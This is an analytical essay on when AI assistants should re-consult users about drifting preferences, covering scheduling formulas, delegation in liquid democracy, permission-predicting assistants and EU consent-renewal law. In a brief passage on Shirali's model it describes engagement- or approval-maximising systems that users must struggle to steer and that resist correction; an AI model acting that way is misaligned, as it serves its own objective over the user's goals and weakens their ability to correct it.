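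Reis points out that even tiny planning costs can justify long gaps between plans, because a slightly outdated plan loses very little. If asking the traveller a question cost a hundredth as much, the best interval would still be a month. The firms in this theory choose their next planning date each time they plan, using what they have just learned. An assistant could do the same and ask again sooner if the user mentions an upcoming job change.

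But a firm pays for its own planning and bears its own losses. With an AI assistant, the user has to answer the questions and bears the harm when the assistant acts on outdated preferences, while the developer usually chooses how often it asks. The developer may make it ask too often to collect more data about users, or too rarely if it worries only about annoying them.

### Adding fatigue

Voters, survey respondents and people approving an agent's actions can all tire of being asked, though the effects vary. Suppose frequent questions make answers less accurate, so that the variance of the error in each answer rises by b/T. If the assistant takes each answer at face value, the error stays in the preference model until the next consultation and does wb/T of harm a month. This has the same form as the cost of asking, so fatigue acts like an extra cost of wb per consultation:

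T = √(2(c + wb) / ws)

If wb = 3, each consultation effectively imposes a burden of 4 instead of 1, and the best interval doubles from 10 months to 20. Errors that occur no matter how often the assistant asks don't affect the best interval, because they add the same harm at every frequency.

The b/T term is an assumption. The survey experiments compared three prompts a day with six or nine, so they can't show how accuracy changes between one question a year and two. Fatigue also depends on the total number of questions a person gets across all topics. An assistant that asks about each of 30 topics once every 10 months asks three questions a month.

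Grouping questions, as the Swiss do on their ballots, shortens the best interval for each topic. Suppose each interruption costs 0.8 and each question another 0.2. One question asked alone costs 1, as before. Five asked together cost 1.8, or 0.36 each, which lowers the best interval from 10 months to 6. The user would answer each question more often but be interrupted only once every six months, compared with every two months on average under five separate schedules.

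### How much weight to give a new answer

An assistant doesn't have to take an answer at face value. A *Kalman filter* is a rule for blending an old estimate with a noisy new reading. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as the exact solution when changes are linear and both the drift and the errors follow a bell curve. The new answer's share of the blend is:

weight = M / (M + R)

M is the variance of the error in the old estimate just before the assistant asks, and R is the variance of the error in the new answer. The new answer gets more weight when the old estimate is uncertain and less when the answer is unreliable. After the assistant combines the old estimate with the new answer, the remaining error variance is M × (1 − weight).

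Suppose the preference drifts by a variance of 1 between consultations. After enough consultations, the weight settles at a constant value.

| Error variance of an answer | Variance before asking | Weight on the new answer | Variance after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 2 |

In the first row, the variance after blending is 1, drift raises it to 2 before the next question, and an answer with weight 1/2 brings it back to 1. If the stored estimate is 4 and the user now says 8, the assistant records 6. With the less reliable answers in the second row, it records about 5.3.

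Older answers still count, but less with each new answer. In the first row, the latest answer has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8. Tomašev and colleagues' model uses a fixed weight of one tenth. A Kalman filter would produce that weight only if the error variance of a reading were 90 times the variance of the drift between readings. The model's readings are perfect, so a Kalman filter would give each one full weight, and the lag would disappear.

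Blending also affects the best interval. If fatigue is the only source of error and wb is still 3, an assistant that gives tired answers less weight should ask about every 14 months, compared with every 20 months for one that takes every answer at face value.

Developers can estimate the drift and the error by asking some questions twice. Two answers given *t* months apart have an average squared difference of 2R + st. Over a few days there is almost no drift, so error causes nearly all the difference, as it probably did in the kidney experiments. If the average squared difference is 4 after a few days and 6.4 after a year, R is 2 and s is 2.4/12, or 0.2. If a bad week affects both answers, the developer will underestimate R.

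Averaging makes sense for a gradual preference, such as how much comfort matters, but not for a choice between distinct alternatives. If a user who always ate meat says they are vegetarian, an assistant shouldn't record them as half vegetarian. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that instead keeps several possible descriptions of what the user wants, each with a weight. The system raises the weights of descriptions that predict the user's choices well and lowers the weights of the others.

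### Discounting old preference data

The same reasoning applies to a model's training data. Standard preference training gives a comparison from two years ago as much weight as one from last week. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimisation so that a comparison's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each time step. With a factor of 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 steps.

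They tested this on Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, using data with simulated preference changes. In one test, opinions on global issues moved gradually from typical American answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted current preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences had changed suddenly and recently, it was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When preferences hadn't changed, it did as well as the standard method.

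These results show that discounting can work, but for one of the datasets, Son and colleagues used the date of the simulated change to choose the discount factor, and real developers don't know when preferences changed. The exact factor may not matter much, though, since accuracy in a separate, simpler experiment ended up similar for factors between 0.5 and 0.9.

Discounting hasn't become a standard part of preference training. In May 2026, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* described current methods as still treating preferences as stable judgments that people can make on the spot. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes avoiding retraining by having a model infer what people currently want from a few recent examples, using how long they took to choose as a sign of how strongly they felt.

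Chatbot memory has a similar problem. Chao and colleagues found that outdated notes can stay alongside newer ones and even rank above them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each preference as a belief, along with the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it still holds. The system did better than other memory systems on two tests of personalised assistants.

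### Schedules and triggers

A *trigger* is an observed event that prompts a consultation, such as a user rejecting three bookings in a row. A system that consults on a schedule sometimes asks when nothing has changed and sometimes leaves a large error in place for months. Using triggers should avoid both problems.

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated the advantage for a machine whose state follows a random walk. The controller resets the machine either at fixed times or when the state reaches a distance *d* from its target. In the travel example, the second method means asking whenever the user's preference has moved *d* points from the stored one.

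The squared distance grows by s a month on average, so it takes an average of d²/s months to reach d². The average squared error over that time is d²/6. A schedule with the same average interval has an average squared error of sT/2, or d²/2. The trigger therefore has one third of the schedule's average squared error while asking just as often. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* later proved that no other rule of this kind does better at the same average rate when only one quantity is drifting.

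With questions every 10 months on average, a trigger would cut the harm staleness does to the traveller from 0.100 to 0.033 a month. Because of that reduction, the assistant could also ask less often. The best average interval would be about 17 months, and the total harm from staleness and questions would fall from 0.200 to about 0.115 a month.

But the controller can observe the machine's state at all times. An assistant that could observe its user's preferences this way would not need to ask about them. At best, a real assistant can detect signs that its preference model is wrong, such as more frequent corrections, without learning the correct preference. The one-third figure therefore shows how much a trigger could help if it detected drift perfectly, and real triggers will do worse.

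Some signs of drift appear in people's behavior. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in data from real users. Interest kept being renewed in 77% of them, faded in 13% and grew into a new focus in 8%. When interest fades, the system could ask whether the old preference still holds. A sudden burst of interest is harder to interpret, because it might reflect a passing need or the start of something lasting.

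Search engines similarly have to decide when to revisit web pages that may have changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) argues that an earlier method relied too heavily on signals of change, and extends that method to allow for unreliable signals.

Unreliable triggers can do worse than a schedule. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared ways of deciding when to retrain a simple prediction model whose data changed over time. Each method could retrain the model only a limited number of times. One trigger responded to a high error rate, and the other to a statistical test for changes in the errors. The table shows average accuracy on simulated data after the data changed, for a model that learned nothing between retrainings.

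| Kind of change | Fixed schedule | Error-rate trigger | Statistical trigger | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Gradual | 71% | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| Back and forth | 56% | 60% | 58% | 53% |

The error-rate trigger used up most of its retraining in response to random noise, before anything had changed. The statistical trigger often missed gradual change. Triggers did slightly better when the data switched back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

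Retraining a model is different from questioning a person, and the hard limit on retraining favoured a schedule that spread the retraining out. But the triggers could also use the right answer after every prediction, an advantage that an assistant would lack. When the model itself learned from each of those answers, the choice between schedule and triggers made no practical difference.

Triggers may also work better with a forced wait between retrainings. The error-rate trigger's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72% when each retraining took longer, which made it wait before starting the next one. An assistant could similarly have a minimum gap between questions that triggers can't override, and a latest date by which it must ask even if no trigger has fired. Dasari leaves such combinations of schedules and triggers to future work.

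### Whether a particular question is worth asking

The interval formula doesn't consider what the assistant is about to do. A question's *value of information* does:

value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

The assistant should ask a question when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work from the 1950s and 1960s, and notes that the burden of an interruption also depends on its timing.

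Suppose the assistant has to book either a train or a flight. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1.

| How sure the assistant is | How often the user's answer is wrong | Expected result without asking | Expected result with asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | Never | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
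| 70% | 10% of the time | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 70% | 30% of the time | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The assistant should ask in the first and third cases. In the last case, the answer is no more reliable than what the assistant already believes, so hearing it wouldn't improve the booking. This is another reason not to question people when they are tired.

The value of a question also rises as a preference model ages. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure just after a consultation, and its confidence falls by one percentage point a month. After nine months it is 90% sure, and the expected loss from booking without asking equals the burden of asking. It should then ask before the next booking, but it can wait if the user isn't planning any trips.

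Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate these values themselves. In one test, an agent could earn 1 point for guessing an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, and the agent would ask more questions when the diagnosis was at stake. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand.

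The two exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty, the agent's average score was −0.96, apparently because it overestimated how much its questions would help. An agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, so it doesn't account for fatigue.

Zhang and colleagues later tried a version of this method in their customer-service experiment. It didn't reduce the demand on users' attention, which scored 30.7 out of 100, compared with 29.5 when agents could ask freely. Task reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4. Simple question limits were far better at reducing the demand on attention, but they lowered reward further. The value-of-information rule is sound, but agents can't yet reliably estimate the values it uses.

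A developer can also tell an agent in words how much its questions burden the user. In *LHAW* (2026), one version of the instructions described the user as a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a failure. The agent completed 56% of the steps in its tasks, compared with 65% when it could ask a supervisor, but each question helped more.

### Random checks

Both triggers and value-of-information estimates can fail when a user's preferences drift without the user saying so. If a user gradually stops caring about comfort but never complains about expensive hotels, no trigger fires. If the assistant takes the lack of complaints as approval, it stays 99% sure, and asking never seems worthwhile.

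A system's own choices can also hide a change in the user's preferences. *PREFER* (2026) tested software that summarises product reviews and learns which aspects of a product each user cares about. When a simulated user's interest shifted to a different aspect, the software adapted only after a delay. A version that chose some of its material at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept showing things the user hadn't previously cared about.

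Developers can therefore question some people at random even when nothing suggests a change. Suppose a developer asks 200 randomly chosen users a yes-or-no question, and 24 of them, or 12%, contradict their stored preference. If the stored preferences were right when recorded and 5% of new answers are mistaken, the share *p* who have really changed satisfies:

0.12 = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

This gives a *p* of about 8%, though with only 200 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The developer can use this estimate to adjust its intervals for everyone, including those it didn't ask.

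Random checks are also useful for a single person. If Alice's assistant always asked on a Sunday evening, it might learn only what she wants on Sunday evenings. But completely random timing leaves some very long gaps. If the chance of a question is the same every day, with an average of one every 10 months, the average harm from staleness is twice that of a regular 10-month schedule. Lengthening or shortening each 10-month interval by a random amount of up to two months adds only about 1% to the harm compared with the regular schedule, and still varies the day and season.

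### When the assumptions fail

Kiley and Vaisey found that many survey answers vary around a stable baseline, so real preferences don't follow a simple random walk. A developer using the model should use *s* for lasting changes in the baseline and count the effects of temporary moods as answer error. This will usually mean longer intervals between consultations and less weight on each new answer.

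*Sudden changes* don't affect the formula much, as long as their timing is unpredictable. Suppose a user has a 2% chance each month of a complete change of mind, which then causes a loss of 1 a month until the assistant finds out. The best interval between consultations is just under 11 months, close to the result for gradual drift. If the cause is visible, such as a new job or a broken leg, the assistant should ask then.

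The formula doesn't work for *irreversible harms*, because it assumes that harm stops once the assistant corrects its preference model. Before an action that can't be undone, the assistant should decide separately whether to ask about that action. If a mistaken deletion would be 1,000 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, asking is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 0.1% chance that the user doesn't want the deletion, even if they answered a related question yesterday.

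An average can hide *unequal stakes*. Suppose ws is 0.01 for 99 users and 1.01 for one person who relies on the assistant for decisions about medical care. The average is 0.02, so a developer with one schedule for everyone would ask every 10 months. The best schedule for the person with high stakes is to ask about every six weeks, and for the others about every 14 months. On the shared schedule, that person's total loss is about 5.2 a month, compared with 1.4 on their own.

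The formula also treats errors in opposite directions as equally bad, which may be wrong for Alice. Refusing her a burger after she has recovered is annoying, but giving her one during a relapse could harm her health. The formula also assumes that preferences drift independently of the system, although a system can shift them itself.

The calculation is harder when people *can't put attention and harm on one scale*, because setting *c* and *w* requires someone to decide how much attention is worth spending to avoid a given harm. Zhang and colleagues report task reward and attention separately because users differ in how they would trade one for the other. In their customer-service results, limiting questions lowered reward by 4.7 points and saved 15.8 points of attention. A user who would give up more than about 0.3 points of reward to save one point of attention should prefer the limit,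 and everyone else should prefer unlimited questions.

Rearranged as c = wsT²/2, the formula also gives the trade-off that an interval implies. A developer that asks once a year is acting as if one consultation is 72 times as bad as the extra monthly harm that builds up in a month of drift. A developer that asks once a month is acting as if it is half as bad. People who can't put a number on the burden of being asked may still be able to say which of these seems closer to right. Alice could also choose the interval directly, by telling her assistant to ask about the rule again in the spring.

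## Can a delegate or a prediction answer in a person's place?

Even if each question is well timed, people can get more questions than they want to answer. They could instead let a *delegate* answer for them, which is a person or system whose authority to do so they can withdraw. Alice might let her sister decide about the food rule, or let her assistant predict what she would say. Either would take less of her attention, but she may not notice when the answer is wrong.

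### How votes pass from person to person

In *liquid democracy*, people can vote on a question themselves or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. They can take their vote back at any time. Lewis Carroll proposed something like this in 1884, as Hall notes in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, but it was hard to run before computers.

Revel, Halpern and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, give an example with seven voters, A to G, who are choosing between two proposals:

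- A passes her vote to B, who passes both votes to D. G also chooses D, so D casts four votes.
- C passes his vote to F, who casts two.
- E casts only her own.

D votes for the first proposal, while E and F vote for the second, so the first wins by 4 to 3. If B then votes for the second proposal herself, she takes A's vote with her, D is left with two votes, and the second proposal wins by 5 to 2. A's vote has switched sides without A doing anything. Interaktive Demokratie's *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback* (2012) presents this as a safeguard, because anyone in a chain can take many votes away from the final representative at once.

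LiquidFeedback is voting software that lets members delegate their votes. Its developers describe a delegation as a default in *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2022). Members can set one for everything, for one subject area or for a single issue, and voting directly overrides it. A delegation therefore works much like a preference model, supplying an answer until the person gives a different one.

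### Super-voters in the Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party ran the largest trial. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed its LiquidFeedback records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and almost 500,000 votes.

The number of active users grew quickly after the party won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin in 2011. It dropped sharply 180 days after a party congress that year. Users were counted as inactive after 180 days without a login, so many had probably stopped logging in when the congress ended. More left during a dispute over whether *super-voters*, members who held many delegations, were undemocratic. The median voter voted eight times, while 54 members voted more than 1,000 times.

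Most voters held no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. The inequality grew over time. Members became less likely to delegate to each other and more likely to choose super-voters who didn't delegate back.

Holding more votes doesn't always give someone more power. If three people hold 5, 4 and 1 votes and a proposal needs more than half, the person with 4 has no more power than the person with 1, because each needs the person with 5 to pass anything. Political scientists measure a voter's theoretical power by counting how often that voter could tip the result. The usual measures assume that voters are as likely to oppose a proposal as to support it. But the Pirates supported most proposals, so many results were close to the two-thirds majority that proposals typically needed. Super-voters could therefore decide more votes than the usual measures indicated.

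Members with this power used it less than they could have. When they were in a position to decide a vote, they reversed the result only about a third of the time. Choosing at random would have reversed it half the time, because one of their two choices always matched the result without them. Overall, 84.9% of results would have been the same with no delegations. Kling and colleagues attribute the members' restraint to public voting and the risk of losing delegations, but warn that it may not last.

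Delegates were a poor guide to what individual members wanted, though. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random members. They may have chosen delegates more for their judgment than for shared views. An AI developer that recorded delegated votes as each member's own preferences would often be wrong.

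### Delegation with tokens

Many blockchain projects let people vote with digital tokens, and more tokens usually give a person more votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) explains that these projects introduced delegation partly to relieve participation fatigue.

Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 such organisations, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17% of voting tokens, and much of this went to a few popular delegates. People with fewer tokens were more likely to delegate, and more active voters received more delegations. Delegation and voting both increased when an organisation created an online hub where people could find delegates.

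Participation was fairly low, even among delegates, so people who delegate can't assume that anyone will vote on their behalf. Some researchers want software to pass unused votes to a backup delegate. Behrens and colleagues object that people learn to choose better delegates by seeing the current ones fail to act, and that automatic reassignment could hide those failures.

### Whether delegates make better decisions

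Revel and colleagues tested delegation with 101 people in six groups, including a sports team and a university class. Participants could answer questions on five topics, such as landmarks and film music, or delegate a topic to someone in their group. They later answered the delegated questions themselves, so the researchers could compare results with and without delegation.

People delegated 28% of the time. Those who delegated a topic knew less about it than those who didn't, by about 8 percentage points, and they tended to choose people who knew more than they did. Delegation increased the share of correct votes in all six groups, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. Revel and colleagues warn that the groups were too few and too small for a firm comparison. The share of correct votes also doesn't show how often the majority was right.

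In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues let participants delegate their votes to better-informed people. Participants delegated too often, and groups did worse than when everyone voted. Delegation can worsen a group's decisions even when people correctly identify the experts, because it reduces the number of independent opinions.

Delegating can make a group much less accurate. Suppose 101 people are each right two-thirds of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they all vote, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but if they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group is right 80% of the time. The same could happen if millions of people let one AI model vote for them, since every copy could make the same mistake.

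These experiments used questions with right answers. A delegate who knows more about trains can tell a traveller which route is faster, but that knowledge doesn't reveal how much the traveller dislikes changing trains. Delegation suits an AI system's users best when they agree on the goal and need someone to work out how to reach it. They can also choose different delegates for different subjects. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) describes liquid democracy as most effective when decisions cover many topics, because people can divide the work.

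### Forgotten delegations

The right to withdraw a delegation protects only people who remember that they made it. Someone who chose a delegate three years ago may have changed their mind since, and so may the delegate. In the travel example, only the user's preference drifted. If the delegate's preference also drifts, independently and at the same rate, the gap between them grows twice as fast, and the best interval between checks falls from 10 months to about 7. If the same events influence both people in the same way, the interval can be longer.

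Kling and colleagues plot when members added and removed delegations, but don't report what share they revoked. A low share would be hard to interpret, because members might have been satisfied with their delegations or might have forgotten them.

LiquidFeedback lets an organisation set a period after which inactive members no longer count, along with any votes delegates cast for them, according to *core.sql* (jbe, 2016), the file that defines its database. The organisation can also require members to confirm their delegations before they finish logging in. This matters because someone who logs in every week to discuss transport could still have a forgotten delegation on health.

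The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, introduced a stricter rule in 2025. Its token holders can lock tokens in accounts that vote automatically by copying other accounts. Every six months, holders must vote, choose which accounts to copy, or confirm their existing choices. Under the design in *Periodic confirmation*, those who do none of these lose their voting power over the seventh month, and the system also clears their choices. They regain their voting power as soon as they act, according to a later post in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*.

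A participant in the same discussion calculated that total voting power had fallen from about 497 million units to 389 million by late March 2025. More than a fifth of the voting power therefore belonged to people who hadn't responded. They may have forgotten, died, lost access or been content with their delegate.

Removing these votes gave everyone else more influence. The share held by DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, rose from 20% to 25.5% although it gained no votes. Critics argued that the rule also made it cheaper to buy a majority. Defenders replied that the inactive holders' tokens were still locked, so nobody could easily buy them, and that counting absent voters could delay urgent security fixes.

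The network had earlier cleared everyone's following choices for one topic. A post in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* reports that participation was about 40% soon afterwards and later recovered to about 60%. Another poster estimated that holders of about 30 million units, roughly 7% of the voting power at the time, had stopped following DFINITY on a different topic and were voting for themselves. This doesn't show how often people revoke delegations in general.

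Holders can confirm all their choices with one button, and they lose rewards if they don't act. Many probably click it without thinking, as people do when coding agents keep asking for approval. A more useful reminder would show how the delegate has voted since the last confirmation, starting with the votes the holder is most likely to disagree with.

### An assistant that predicts permissions

An AI assistant can also act as a delegate by predicting what its user would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share in various situations. They built a model to predict these decisions from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

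The model was right 66.9% of the time without data on a person's earlier decisions. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%. The full system reached 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it made only its highest-confidence predictions.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. The model's overall accuracy and other reported scores imply that one answer made up about 70% of people's responses, so a system that always gave that answer would be right about 70% of the time, if the mix of requests was the same in each test. The improvement from a few past decisions is better evidence that the model learned something about individuals.

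When the assistant predicts a user's preferences from those of similar people, it in effect lets those people answer for the user. The user never chose them and may not know they have any influence. This works for common preferences but is most likely to fail people with unusual needs. For example, most people might let a clinic see their home address, but someone hiding from a violent former partner might not.

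The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants often allowed more or less sharing than was appropriate. A model that copies people's decisions perfectly will copy their mistakes too. The study doesn't show how accurate a prediction remains a year later.

### Predicting how people would vote

A developer could use similar methods to predict how each member of the public would vote on a change to its model. The total could be accurate even if many individual predictions were wrong, as long as the errors cancelled out.

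Suppose 52% of people support a change, and a model predicts 87% of individual votes correctly. If it is equally accurate for supporters and opponents, it estimates support at about 51% and gets the majority right. If it instead misclassifies 20% of supporters and 5% of opponents, it is still right about 87% of people, but it estimates support at 44%, and the developer rejects a change that most people want.

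Predicting more people's votes wouldn't fix this, because the model would make the same kinds of mistakes about them. The developer would have to ask a random sample of people how they would vote, then use their answers to correct the estimate. It would need to repeat the survey when circumstances changed, since a model trained on old votes could miss a change in everyone's views.

Accurate predictions also can't replace participation for people who value it. In follow-up interviews, some participants in Revel and colleagues' study said they never delegated, however little they knew, because they wanted to be part of the decision.

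### Learning from behaviour instead of asking

If an assistant learns from people's behaviour, people may have to change how they behave to teach it what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this problem for systems designed to keep people engaged, such as music and video services.

In the model, a person deliberately decides whether to start something, but impulse determines how long they continue. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The system observes only that they listen longer to the singer.

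Suppose they listen for an average of 30 minutes when they accept the singer and 10 minutes when they accept calm music. If they accept the singer with probability *f* and always accept calm music, the system gains more from calm music only when:

30 × f < 10

They therefore have to reject the singer more than two-thirds of the time. Each time, they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that people who look far enough ahead will do this and steer the system, while others will end up serving the system's goal instead. Other users who really do want the singer can make steering harder, because the system has to distinguish between the two kinds of user.

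Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead people need to look, because they can use it to show that they don't want something without stopping listening altogether. This is a good argument for asking. A question such as "Do you want this singer while you work?" could save someone weeks of skipping songs they enjoy.

These results come from a mathematical model, not measurements of real users, and the model assumes that the system maximises engagement. An assistant designed to serve the user's goals would have less incentive to resist correction. But if it learned only from listening time, it could still wrongly conclude that the user wants to hear the singer at work. Shirali notes that the same analysis applies to systems that maximise human approval.

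### When to hand the question back

A prediction doesn't need to be equally accurate for every decision. Let *q* be the probability that the user would agree to share some data, and *c* the burden of asking them. Sharing against their wishes does harm *A*, while withholding data they would have shared does harm *B*. If the user would answer correctly, the assistant should ask when:

c / B < q < 1 − c / A

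Below this range, it can withhold the data without asking, and above it, it can share. With *c* set to 1 and some invented harms, the ranges are:

| Decision | Harm of wrongly sharing | Harm of wrongly withholding | Ask when *q* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an airline the user prefers an aisle seat | 5 | 5 | 20% and 80% |
| Giving a hotel the user's passport number | 100 | 5 | 20% and 99% |
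| Giving a new doctor the user's medical records | 100 | 100 | 1% and 99% |

An assistant that is 94.4% sure can share a person's seat preference but should ask before sharing their passport number. Wu and colleagues report 94.4% as an average, so some confident predictions may be reliable enough for higher stakes and others may be less reliable. Random checks can show whether the assistant is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence.

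An assistant should also ask the user when it meets an unfamiliar kind of request, when its evidence is old, or when the user's past choices conflict with those of similar people, because its confidence score may not reflect these problems. Users also need to see what it decided for them. LiquidFeedback makes votes public partly so that members can check their delegates, and an assistant could keep a private list for each user of the questions it answered without asking.

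Predicting an answer correctly isn't always enough. Alice's assistant might be 99% sure that she would say "yes" to a burger at eleven at night, but under her rule it should disregard that answer and predict what she would say on a calm morning.

Alice's sister could do better at night, because she can talk to Alice and hear whether Alice has really changed her mind. But if Alice can dismiss her sister at any moment, she can do it when she is hungry. Alice might therefore agree in advance that her sister's authority over the rule ends the morning after Alice withdraws it.

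## When must consent be renewed, and when is asking again pressure?

Alice's sister can answer for her only because Alice once agreed to it. That permission can go out of date just as a preference can, so someone has to check now and then whether it still stands. But if Alice had refused, and her sister had raised the subject every evening until Alice gave in, her yes would mean very little.

Data protection regulators deal with both questions, because companies need people's consent for many uses of their data. Under European rules, companies must sometimes ask again after a person says yes, and some must wait before asking again after a person says no. Most of these rules concern advertising and website cookies, but the same choices arise for an AI system that stores people's permissions.

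### When a permission runs out

A *consent refresh* means asking people to renew a permission they gave earlier. UK law sets no time limit on consent. *What is valid consent?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that consent tends to degrade over time and that how long it lasts depends on what people agreed to and what they would expect. For example, if gym members sign up for emails about getting in shape for this year's summer holiday, their consent expires when the summer ends.

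Consent sometimes has to be renewed however recent it is, mainly when the data will be used for a new purpose. Suppose a user lets an assistant read her calendar to schedule meetings, and a week later the developer wants to use the calendar to recommend restaurants. If the developer relies on consent, it has to ask her again, even if the two purposes are compatible. The ICO says there is "no such thing as 'evolving' consent", and that a company can't infer a broader permission from someone's failure to object.

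When no particular event prompts renewal, regulators suggest renewing consent on a schedule. The UK's ICO suggests refreshing it at "user-friendly intervals". *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that the ICO recommends considering a refresh every two years if in doubt. Osborne Clarke's *French data protection authority adopts final guidelines on cookies* explains that the French regulator, the CNIL, wants companies to judge the period for cookies case by case but treats six months as best practice.

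According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, the CNIL wants consent renewed because people may forget they gave it. The right to withdraw doesn't help people who have forgotten, just as it didn't help those who had forgotten their delegations.

This minimum requirement to refresh consent applies only to people who agreed. A refusal can also go out of date, but nobody has to check. A user who turned off an assistant's memory two years ago might now find it useful, but no rule about refreshing consent requires the developer to mention it again.

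### Limits on asking again

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets the clearest limit on how often a company may ask again for consent. It applies to gatekeepers, which are very large companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper needs consent for, among other things, combining a person's data across its services. If the person refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year".

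According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, draft guidelines on the Act tell gatekeepers not to get around this by presenting slightly modified requests for essentially the same purposes within the year. But the draft leaves gaps. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the year starts only when a user actively makes a choice, so closing the window doesn't count as a refusal. A new request may also be permissible if the user switches to another device or deletes the cookie that recorded their answer. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of this year.

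The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover and defines them broadly enough to include many AI assistants. But the limit applies only if the Commission has designated the company as a gatekeeper for that service, and only to the uses of data that the Act names. It wouldn't stop an assistant from asking every evening whether Alice wanted to drop her food rule.

The EU's Digital Services Act, also from 2022, is less exact. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, including "repeatedly requesting" a choice that the user has already made, especially through disruptive pop-ups. The article sets no maximum number of requests and no waiting period. It also excludes practices that data protection or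 consumer law already covers, which include many requests for consent to use data.

The EU may soon limit how often websites can repeat a refused cookie request. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, partly to "limit consent fatigue" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Under the proposal, a website would have to wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed on a four-month wait instead (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

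Neither version is law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. The governments' text would then give each country 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law. It would also require websites to let people refuse with one click.

The governments dropped the part of the Commission's proposal under which websites would have to obey an automatic signal from the browser. People could then have set their answer once, which would have reduced the number of requests much further. According to an earlier compromise text from the Council of the EU, repeated requests are a problem because people who have refused may consent "just in order to avoid repeating requests". The CNIL had already warned that people might accept cookies "out of weariness", according to the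 trade publication AdExchanger.

Businesses object to these limits. CCIA, a technology industry group, asks lawmakers to oppose the six-month wait in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026). Agence Europe reports that media associations called the Commission's new consent rules "disproportionate and unworkable" because publishers could no longer ask their users for consent effectively and would lose revenue. The lost revenue is a real cost, but the objection also shows how much companies expect to gain from asking again.

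### Why repetition favours one answer

Suppose a person says yes to a request 10% of the time. A company asks once a month for a year, stops as soon as the person says yes, and treats that yes as permanent. The probability that the person has consented by the end of the year is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

The person's view hasn't changed, but the company has turned a nine-in-ten chance of refusal into a probable yes by asking again after each no and stopping only at a yes.

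A waiting period slows this down but doesn't stop it. The table shows the same person over five years.

| Time between requests | Requests in five years | Probability of having said yes |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 99.8% |
| Four months | 15 | 79% |
| Six months | 10 | 65% |
| One year | 5 | 41% |

These figures depend on how the 10% chance of a yes is spread across people, because asking again gains consent only from people whose answers vary. If one person in ten always says yes and the other nine never do, asking 12 times gets no more consent than asking once. If half of people never agree and the other half agree 20% of the time, one request gets a yes from 10% of people, but 12 requests get at least one yes from 47%.

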